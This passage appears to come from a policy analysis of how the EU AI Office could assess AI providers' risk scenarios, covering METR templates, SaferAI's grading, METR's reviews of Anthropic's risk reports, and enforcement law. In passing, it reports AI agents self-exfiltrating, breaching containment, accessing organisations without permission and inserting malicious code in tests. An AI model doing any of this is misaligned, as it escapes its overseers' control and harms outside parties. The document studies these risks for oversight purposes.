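This scenario falls between a narrative and a causal chain in its level of detail. It includes a target, a sequence of steps and a severity, but leaves out the probability and who is running the AI system. A state agency, a criminal gang and a model acting on its own would have different tools and motives, and customer checks would stop some of them but not others. Evaluators would have to decide who is running the system before they could design a realistic test.

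The biological scenario has the opposite strengths. Its attacker is a malicious person with basic knowledge of biology who gets step-by-step help from the model with growing a dangerous pathogen. Evaluators can work out from this whom to recruit for an experiment. But the scenario stops before the attacker releases the pathogen and doesn't cover how many people die, so a provider couldn't estimate severity from it.

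Some scenarios also fit under more than one risk. Two of the six cyber scenarios involve an AI system that steals a copy of itself or takes over computers without permission. Both could equally be listed under loss of control, which would leave four cyber scenarios about more conventional attacks.

METR lists benchmarks next to the scenarios, but warns that the scores don't clearly map to a model's capacity for real harm. One benchmark measures how well a model finds software flaws, which is only one part of attacking a power grid. The list shows which tests seem relevant, but not what score would make a scenario likely.

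METR replaced this version in August 2025, after the final Code appeared, with its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The new version gives required safeguards for its cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control tiers, but no lists of scenarios. The Code's drafters had made a similar change, removing the minimum number of scenarios and the requirements for what they must contain.

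The new tiers are easier to measure. For example, a model reaches the cyber tier if it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. But a developer that copied the template would still need to explain what harm such a result made likely. The older version described harms vividly but linked them only weakly to the tests, so a good framework would combine its descriptions of harm with the new tiers' measurable thresholds.

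For biological risk, METR relied on what companies were already doing. It noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each treated a model (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, respectively) as possibly having reached a dangerous threshold, and had added safeguards. METR presumed that any model with similar benchmark results would reach METR's own tier. This is close to the shared custom that "best practice" requires, but the custom covers when to add safeguards, not how to write scenarios.

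### The published practices compared

This table compares these documents with the fraud scenario that Jackson and colleagues reproduced from the safety framework of Meta, which hasn't signed the Code:

| Document and date | Specified risks covered | Published scenarios | Level of detail | Link to evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | All four | None | Capability tiers with short examples for three risks, none for manipulation | OpenAI states that its evaluations test its scenarios |
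| Anthropic, *Risk Report*, August 2026 | Loss of control, plus chemical and biological weapons | Specific pathways for misalignment | Pathways with their own risk assessments | Alignment tests support part of the argument |
| Meta, safety framework, as reproduced in 2026 | Large-scale fraud, in the part reproduced | One for fraud | Outcome, short narrative and required abilities | Evaluators can test for the listed abilities |
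| METR template, April 2025 | All four | Six for cyber offence, two for CBRN and four for automated AI research, among others | Short narratives, some with damage in dollars | Benchmarks listed, without a clear mapping to harm |
| METR template, August 2025 | All four | None under the tiers for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control | Tiers and required safeguards | Test results define some tiers |

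A provider could borrow something useful from each row, but the table doesn't show a settled custom. Even the basic unit differs, since OpenAI publishes levels of capability, Anthropic publishes pathways, and Meta publishes outcomes.

### The December 2025 grading

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison from the research organisation SaferAI, graded twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

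Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. For example, suppose two companies are graded on two equally weighted criteria. One scores 60% for risk modelling and 0% for searching for unknown risks, and the other scores 10% and 40%. Their totals are 30% and 25%, but the ceiling is (60 + 40) ÷ 2 = 50%.

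The ceiling was 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other, without waiting for new research. But the Code defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers", which hardly describes a practice that only one company follows. Best practice in the legal sense could therefore be much lower than what is feasible.

Scenario work belongs mainly to risk identification, which has three parts: classifying known risks, looking for unknown ones and risk modelling. The median for risk identification was 16% and the ceiling was 47%. For risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17% and the ceiling was 39%, the lowest ceiling of the four groups. The ceiling for governance was 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this difference may arise because companies can take governance practices from other industries, while methods of analysing AI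 risks are still under development.

The four ceilings average 53.75%, which suggests that each group counts for about a quarter of the total. Risk modelling is only one of three parts of its group, so it probably counts for much less than that. A company's total score is therefore a poor measure of its scenarios, since a company could score well mainly because it has a risk officer and good internal audits.

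Two of the gaps the researchers found matter directly for scenarios. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as CBRN and cyber offence. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Even a detailed scenario with a probability can't settle whether to release a model if nobody has decided what probability is too high.

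OpenAI's later figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion don't solve this problem, because they only define how bad an event has to be. A risk tolerance also needs a probability, such as less than one event of that severity in a thousand years.

Stelling and colleagues also criticise phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which leave companies free to decide later. Some of this language remains in newer documents. In its 2026 Framework, for example, OpenAI says it "may" seek input from external experts. The Code is also partly to blame, because it asks for "appropriate" scenarios, and a company can repeat that wording without committing to anything more definite.

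The grades measure what companies promise in their frameworks, not how well they do the work. A company could have fifty carefully researched scenarios in an internal folder and still score badly, while another could get credit for promising regular risk modelling and then do it poorly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the scoring involves judgement. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote the earlier proposal that its benchmark comes from. A different team might have given more weight to test results or to a company's record. The low scores are good evidence that companies made few verifiable commitments in 2025, but much weaker evidence about the quality of confidential scenario sets in late 2026.

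### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Reviewers with access to a company's risk reports can examine the analysis itself. METR has done this several times for Anthropic, and in one review it found the kind of omission that can go unnoticed in a set of scenarios.

Anthropic's February report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found in May that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, but METR still thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it automated the whole process.

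The omission matters because a company can rule out full automation and still face much of the danger. Suppose researchers need 24 months to develop a new generation of models. If AI does half of the work almost instantly, they need only 12. People still do essential jobs, so the scenario "AI replaces the researchers" hasn't happened. But everyone who tests models, writes safeguards or drafts laws has half as long to prepare for the next generation.

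Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report of 5 November, for which four researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

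METR reviewed the misalignment section separately in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its attempts to train models to behave well.

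They accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected much of the evidence for it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Their reason for agreeing holds only while models aren't capable enough to carry out a long, secret sabotage campaign. Under that condition, a company can overlook several ways such a campaign might begin without changing its conclusion. Once models are capable enough, every overlooked pathway could matter, so a list that was adequate for one generation of models could be inadequate for the next, even if Anthropic made no mistake in the first assessment.

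The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or prevent its publication, but made no redactions. METR changed some wording and clarified some points after comments from the company, but kept all its conclusions. The criticism is more credible because Anthropic could have blocked it, but a favourable review under the same terms would be less convincing.

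METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate inside a company but outside its control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Using the same scenario for each company makes them easier to compare. Companies can join such an exercise without having signed the Code, as Meta did.

### Why companies withhold detail

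In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it redacts information from its public reports if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it is commercially sensitive and publishing it would bring too little public benefit in return. Technical employees and some outside reviewers can read the removed text, and Anthropic asks the reviewers whether the redactions are appropriate. METR received an unredacted version of the report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

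The first reason is strong for a step-by-step biological scenario. It also applies to some loss-of-control scenarios, since describing the weak points in a company's monitoring could help a thief or a disloyal employee.

Commercial sensitivity is harder for outsiders to assess. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's November report on the speed of AI research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own work. The concern is reasonable, because a method that doubles a company's research speed is valuable, and spreading it could increase the risk. But the redaction also prevented the public from checking a very important finding. One sceptic wrote that the report was "missing too much", and other critics doubted that METR could act as a real check while it relied on Anthropic's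 cooperation.

METR has negotiated some protection against misleading redactions. For its November review, it was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. Readers still can't see that material, but they can tell whether an important part of the argument is hidden.

Commercial secrecy doesn't justify withholding scenarios from the AI Office, so a public document with little detail doesn't prove that the company's analysis lacks detail. OpenAI, for example, might have given the Office two detailed scenarios or eighty.

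Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its August report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who assume the confidential analysis is more careful could therefore misjudge both the analysis and the risk.

Secrecy also makes it harder for a best practice to develop, because providers can't accept a method they have never seen. But much of the useful information about a scenario set wouldn't help an attacker or a competitor. A company could publish, for example, that it wrote fourteen CBRN scenarios, that nine concern biological weapons and two concern accidents, and that its evaluations cover eleven. It could also say which kinds of attacker it left out. Other providers would then learn for the first time how their own numbers compare.

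## How the AI Office can judge a scenario analysis

The AI Office has strong powers to obtain information and can demand the scenarios themselves, whereas outsiders can grade only what companies publish. But it has no agreed method for deciding whether the scenarios are good enough.

### What signing the Code changes

Under Article 55(2), only compliance with a harmonised European standard gives a company a "presumption of conformity", which obliges the regulator to treat it as compliant until proven otherwise. The presumption applies only to the duties the standard covers. Commentators often claim, wrongly, that following the Code also creates this presumption. Until a harmonised standard exists, a company can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, but this is not conclusive evidence. The Commission's announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start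 to apply tomorrow* (2025) offers signatories "reduced burden and increased legal certainty", which is less than a presumption.

Suppose a signatory has written four cyber scenarios. If it had met a harmonised standard that required four, the AI Office would have to show why the signatory still fell short, but under the Code the Office can ask the signatory why four were appropriate. The checklist in Measure 8.1 creates a presumption for that measure only.

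A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body develops at the Commission's request. None seems to exist yet for the duties in Article 55. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the Commission to request further standards, but only for high-risk AI systems. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now assesses whether the codes cover the obligations in the Act and publishes its view on whether they are adequate. If it finds a code inadequate, it can still write common rules, which could include minimum requirements for scenarios.

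A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis that compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Meta could use a method other than written scenarios, such as a statistical model of fraud losses, but it would have to show that the method covers the same dangers. The gap analysis would be awkward for Measure 2.2, since it is hard to measure how far a method falls short of "appropriate".

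Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because *Article 101* requires the European Commission to take commitments in codes of practice into account when it sets the amount. This will probably help companies that tried to keep their commitments, but a company that signed and then wrote no scenarios is unlikely to get a lower fine.

### From an information request to a fine

Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's compliance documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can therefore ask for the full scenarios even if the Model Report only summarises them. According to Mondaq, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

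If the answers are insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel formally warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out what access the Commission can demand. This can include the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, as well as every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' work, so that the provider can't see which attacks they had in mind.

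An evaluation can test an assumption in a scenario. In the earlier hospital example, the provider assumed that half of the criminal groups would get past the model's refusals, and estimated 0.2 attacks a year. If the evaluators' results suggested that 90% would get past them, the estimate would rise to 10 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.36, above the provider's own limit of 0.3. But testing the model doesn't reveal which scenarios the provider failed to write, so somebody still has to think of those.

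Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which concern documentation and legal representatives, but not with Article 55. The Commission can also ask for safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. On a literal reading, it can't simply order a provider to write more scenarios. It may be able to get them by agreement, because a provider can offer commitments to address a systemic risk and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

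Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, and the 3% limit to those above it, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to provide information or access, but the limit of 3% or €15 million also applies to providers of general-purpose models in those cases, as Mondaq explains.

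Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, it can act sooner, including by temporarily keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show an infringement.

The Commission has five years from the end of a continuing infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If a company's scenarios were inadequate until March 2027 and the Commission asked about them in January 2030, it could still impose a fine in January 2035, when few of the people who wrote the scenarios may still work there.

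The Omnibus left Articles 55, 91 to 93 and 101 unchanged. The new inspection powers it gave the AI Office cover AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, not the models themselves.

### What the Commission has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first requests on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the weekend of 29 August, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

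*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, which it didn't name. Many of the requests concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The safety requests went to only some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission had already been in close contact with others. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the main safety question was how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models.

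Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though any answer it gives must be correct. The rules for models seem stricter. Mondaq describes requests under Article 91 as binding, and Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request that exposes the company to a fine. The title probably means that the request is a mild first step but that companies still have to answer it.

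None of these accounts mentions risk scenarios, but providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which may have covered them. The questions about monitoring and outside evaluation also concern evidence a provider would use to check its scenarios.

The next requests were closer to asking about scenarios. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) identifies the incidents as the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the requests covered every instance in which a model had breached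 containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment as a result.

To answer that last question well, a company has to explain whether its scenarios already covered such an escape. If they did, the Office can ask why the safeguards failed, and if not, whether the company has added a scenario that does. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have announced any formal evaluation of a model, any measures under Article 93 or any fine.

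### Who would read the scenarios

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official whom Soares quotes. Stan (2026) similarly reports 36 specialists in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Pisonero Hernández reports 40 in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, subject to the 2027 budget. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the Office but also gives it many AI systems to supervise. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Christoph.

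The AI Office could probably review each company's scenarios thoroughly once a year, but it would have to be selective about individual models. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that one specialist needs six weeks to review a company's scenarios for one risk. Reviewing the four specified risks at eight companies once a year would take 4 × 8 × 6 = 192 weeks, or between four and five full-time staff. Reviewing all four risks for every new model, at two models a month, would take 576 weeks, or about 13 staff. That is a third of the safety team, which also has to test models and investigate incidents.

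The AI Office can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel first met in person on 23 November 2026 and discussed its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, CBRN risk, loss of control, and manipulation and related social risks. Its members had also contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

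Before the Commission chose the scientific panel's members, Zenner (2025) doubted in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the selection rules would produce enough specialists. Each member state normally gets at least one expert, and 48 of the 60 members must come from the EU or four associated countries. Zenner preferred researchers who had tested the most advanced models themselves. That experience would be particularly useful for judging scenarios, because an AI generalist may not notice that a biological scenario omits the hardest laboratory step.

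The Office is also buying technical help. A tender for assistance on AI safety covers the specified risks and, according to a European Commission page, has a separate part on testing AI agents. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), so it doesn't have to rely only on what providers report.

The Commission may find it harder to find independent experts than qualified ones. Before it appoints outside experts for an evaluation, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. Many of the best-qualified evaluators have, because they learned to test these models by working with the companies. Such a contract doesn't automatically exclude them, but a provider can object to an expert it considers biased.

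The Office is exploring another option in a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what records these evaluators should see, how long they should stay and what they may publish. An embedded evaluator could watch a company choose its scenarios instead of reconstructing the choice from documents. Employees can also report suspected violations through a whistleblower tool, which could help the Office learn whether a company wrote its scenarios only after deciding to release the model.

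### How the Commission judges online platforms

The Commission already judges risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, which sets no fixed method for them. Very large platforms and search engines must assess systemic risks from their services, such as the spread of illegal products, but that law doesn't set how many risks or scenarios they must analyse.

The Commission's findings against the online marketplace Temu are the most useful precedent. In July 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Temu had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products on its site. It said Temu's 2024 assessment was inaccurate and relied on general industry information rather than details about Temu's own marketplace. The Commission had also made test purchases and concluded that shoppers were very likely to come across non-compliant products, including baby toys and small electronics.

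The Commission reached this view by comparing the assessment with the actual service and finding that they didn't match. It didn't need a required number of scenarios to do this. An AI provider could face the same criticism if its biological scenarios summarised what language models can generally do, without using its own model's test results or information about its own customers. Copying scenarios from a public template would be risky for the same reason.

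The precedent has limits. The Digital Services Act expressly requires assessments to be specific to the service, whereas Article 55 has no such wording. The Commission could also confirm that a dangerous toy was on sale by buying it, but it can't test a pandemic scenario by making it happen. And preliminary findings set out the Commission's case before the company has replied, so they are better evidence of how the Commission reasons than of what a court would accept.

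In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok because it had not assessed the risks of a new app, which rewarded users for watching videos, before launching it. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU, and the Commission made the withdrawal binding within four months. A missing assessment is much easier to prove than a poor one. In February 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings in a second case, about addictive design. It objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children used the app at night. An AI provider that ignores its own usage data when it writes manipulation scenarios could face a similar objection.

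The Commission also opened an investigation of X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes. The investigation covers, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to the platform. The case will show how the Commission judges whether a company foresaw the risks of an AI model, though under a different law.

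These proceedings take time. Christoph notes that none of the early cases under the Digital Services Act led to a fine in the first year. Still, he thinks the cases changed platforms' behaviour, because companies could see the Commission requesting information and publishing its objections.

### Checking the process and the reasons

The simplest test for the AI Office is whether a provider used a sensible process. It can ask who wrote the scenarios, when, which sources they used and which candidate scenarios they rejected. Even officials with no expertise in virology can notice that nobody with a biology background took part, or that the scenarios were written a week after the model's release.

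This test is easy to apply, its results are predictable, and a company can prepare for it. But it favours companies that are good at paperwork. A large provider could hold six workshops and still overlook an obvious danger, while two skilled specialists at a small company might write better scenarios in two weeks and keep few notes. The Office should treat a bad process as a warning sign and read the scenarios before concluding that they are inadequate.

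The AI Office learns more by asking for reasons. If a provider modelled nine of 60 possible attacks, the Office can ask why it left out the other 51 and whether including them could have changed the decision on release. Experts can check an answer like "We expected them to add less than 5% to the total, for these reasons", but not one like "We focused on the most relevant scenarios".

This test fits the Code's definition of "appropriate" best, because a provider has to explain why its set is suitable and necessary for the decision. A provider can fail it even if its model is safe, as METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest. That result is consistent with Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks as well as avoid harm. The main danger is that the test rewards skilful writing. The Office can reduce this problem by asking for the reasons the provider recorded at the time and giving less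 weight to explanations written after the request.

### Comparing companies with each other

Only the AI Office receives every signatory's Model Report, so only it can compare them all. If five companies each wrote seven to eleven cyber scenarios and a sixth wrote three, the Office would have good reason to look more closely at the sixth. It could also notice that four companies had considered attacks on water systems and two hadn't.

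The comparison is much weaker as proof. The company with three scenarios might have written broader ones, or its model might be less capable or available only to vetted customers. And if all six companies had overlooked the same danger, each would look normal. Comparing the kinds of attacker, target and safeguard the scenarios cover would be more informative than comparing the number of scenarios.

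Fairness is also a problem, because the sixth company can't see its competitors' confidential scenarios and so couldn't have known that three was unusual. If the Commission based a fine on the comparison, the company would have a right to see the evidence. The 2026 implementing regulation normally gives full documents only to the company's outside lawyers and experts, who aren't allowed to pass them on. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document or black out parts of it. It might well do so with a detailed plan for a biological attack, which would make the comparison harder for the company to challenge.

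### Writing a scenario the provider missed

The Office could also write its own scenario and ask why the provider didn't include it, which is the most direct way to expose a gap. Evaluators could then use the powers in Article 92 to test whether the model can do what the scenario requires.

Finding one serious scenario that a provider missed proves little about the quality of its work, because with enough reviewers, someone is likely to find a gap even in a good analysis. Suppose each of the 60 panel members has only a 5% chance of thinking of a serious scenario that a good analysis missed. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one member succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

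This test is fair only if the provider could have foreseen the missed scenario from information available at the time and the scenario matters to the decision. If the hospital example's limit of 0.3 attacks a year applied to all attacks on critical services, a missed scenario that added 0.02 to the estimated 0.2 wouldn't change the decision. One that added 0.15 would raise the total to 0.35, and the provider should not have released the model without further safeguards.

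Even with these conditions, experts will disagree about the added number. The Office would have a stronger case if it first sent the scenario to the provider and asked for an estimate. If the provider could explain within a few weeks why the scenario was negligible, that would show its analysis was sound, even though it had never written the scenario down. If the provider refused to consider a plausible scenario, or needed months to work out what its model could do, that would point to a more serious problem than a missing scenario.

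### Judging after an incident

After an incident, the Office no longer has to argue that a scenario is realistic. It can check the provider's documents to see whether the provider had considered anything similar. This takes little work, and the public will expect it.

Judging an assessment by whether one of its scenarios happens can also be very unfair. Suppose ten companies each have five scenarios, and each scenario has a 2% chance of happening each year. Even if every estimate is correct, one of the fifty will happen in an average year. If the Office treated each event as proof of a bad assessment, it would regularly punish companies that had done good work. It would also overlook companies that had terrible scenarios but had been lucky.

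It is fairer to judge a company by what it knew before the incident. OpenAI had warning signs in the weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the Office could reasonably expect it to have had a scenario by then about a model escaping from testing, even if demanding one a year earlier would have been harsh. Other companies have had less excuse for omitting such a scenario since July. Wright describes a similar case at the UK's AI Security Institute, where agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, including an attempt to get malicious code into a real software project.

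The Commission asked what OpenAI and Anthropic changed in their risk assessment. This question largely avoids the problem of hindsight because it tests how they responded to evidence that every provider now has, not whether they predicted a surprising event.

### What an EU court would check

Companies can challenge any Commission decision under the Act before the Court of Justice of the European Union, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* sets out. EU courts generally leave the authority some room for judgement in technically complex cases, so the judges wouldn't write their own list of cyber scenarios. They would generally look for procedural failings, factual mistakes, inadequate reasons and manifest errors.

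This review can still be demanding. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it supports the Commission's conclusions. A decision that stated only that "nine scenarios are too few" would probably fail. The Commission would have to identify what was missing and show why it mattered.

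The Court also considers whether the Commission's technical advisers are qualified. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university wanted to import an electron microscope duty-free, and the Commission refused. The Court declared the refusal invalid, partly because the group of experts behind it lacked the necessary scientific knowledge and partly because the university had no chance to explain its position. The case is another reason to take Zenner's concern about the panel seriously. If the Commission rejected a provider's biological scenarios on the advice of experts who had never studied pathogens, the provider would have a good argument on appeal.

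In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though the scientific evidence was incomplete, but it also held that authorities can't base precautionary measures on a purely hypothetical risk. The AI Office could therefore rely on an attack scenario that has no precedent, but only if it had supporting evidence, such as test results or near misses.

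The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission has imposed. A company that admitted its scenarios were poor could still argue that €300 million was too much for a first offence under a new and unclear rule.

### Fines under a vague duty

EU law allows a fine only if a company could have known that its conduct was unlawful. A rule can meet this requirement of legal certainty without specifying a number. In *Evonik Degussa v Commission* (2008), the Court accepted that companies may need case law and expert advice to understand a general rule, and it expects professional businesses to take particular care. So a major AI developer can't avoid every fine by arguing that "appropriate" is vague.

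But the vagueness limits what the Commission can safely punish. A signatory that wrote no loss-of-control scenarios would have little defence, because the Code names that risk and requires scenarios for it. Nor would a company that ignored repeated warnings from its own tests. By contrast, a company that wrote nine carefully reasoned scenarios could hardly have known that an official would later want twelve. The Commission would also have to show negligence or intent, which is difficult if competent experts still disagree about the right answer.

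Guidance would make later fines easier to defend. If the AI Office announced in 2027 that every set of biological scenarios should include laboratory accidents, a provider that left them out in 2028 couldn't claim surprise. The Office couldn't fairly use the same guidance to punish a provider for leaving them out in 2026, unless the omission was already clearly unreasonable then. EU courts also protect a company that relied on precise assurances from an authority, but the Office doesn't give such an assurance by receiving a Model Report without comment.

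Until there is guidance, the Commission can enforce a clear request for information more easily than the vague duty. It could ask a provider to list every cyber scenario it considered before releasing a model, with dates and reasons for each rejection. If the provider invented a list afterwards or left out an embarrassing document, the Commission could fine it up to the same 3% for the false answer, without proving how many scenarios would have been enough.
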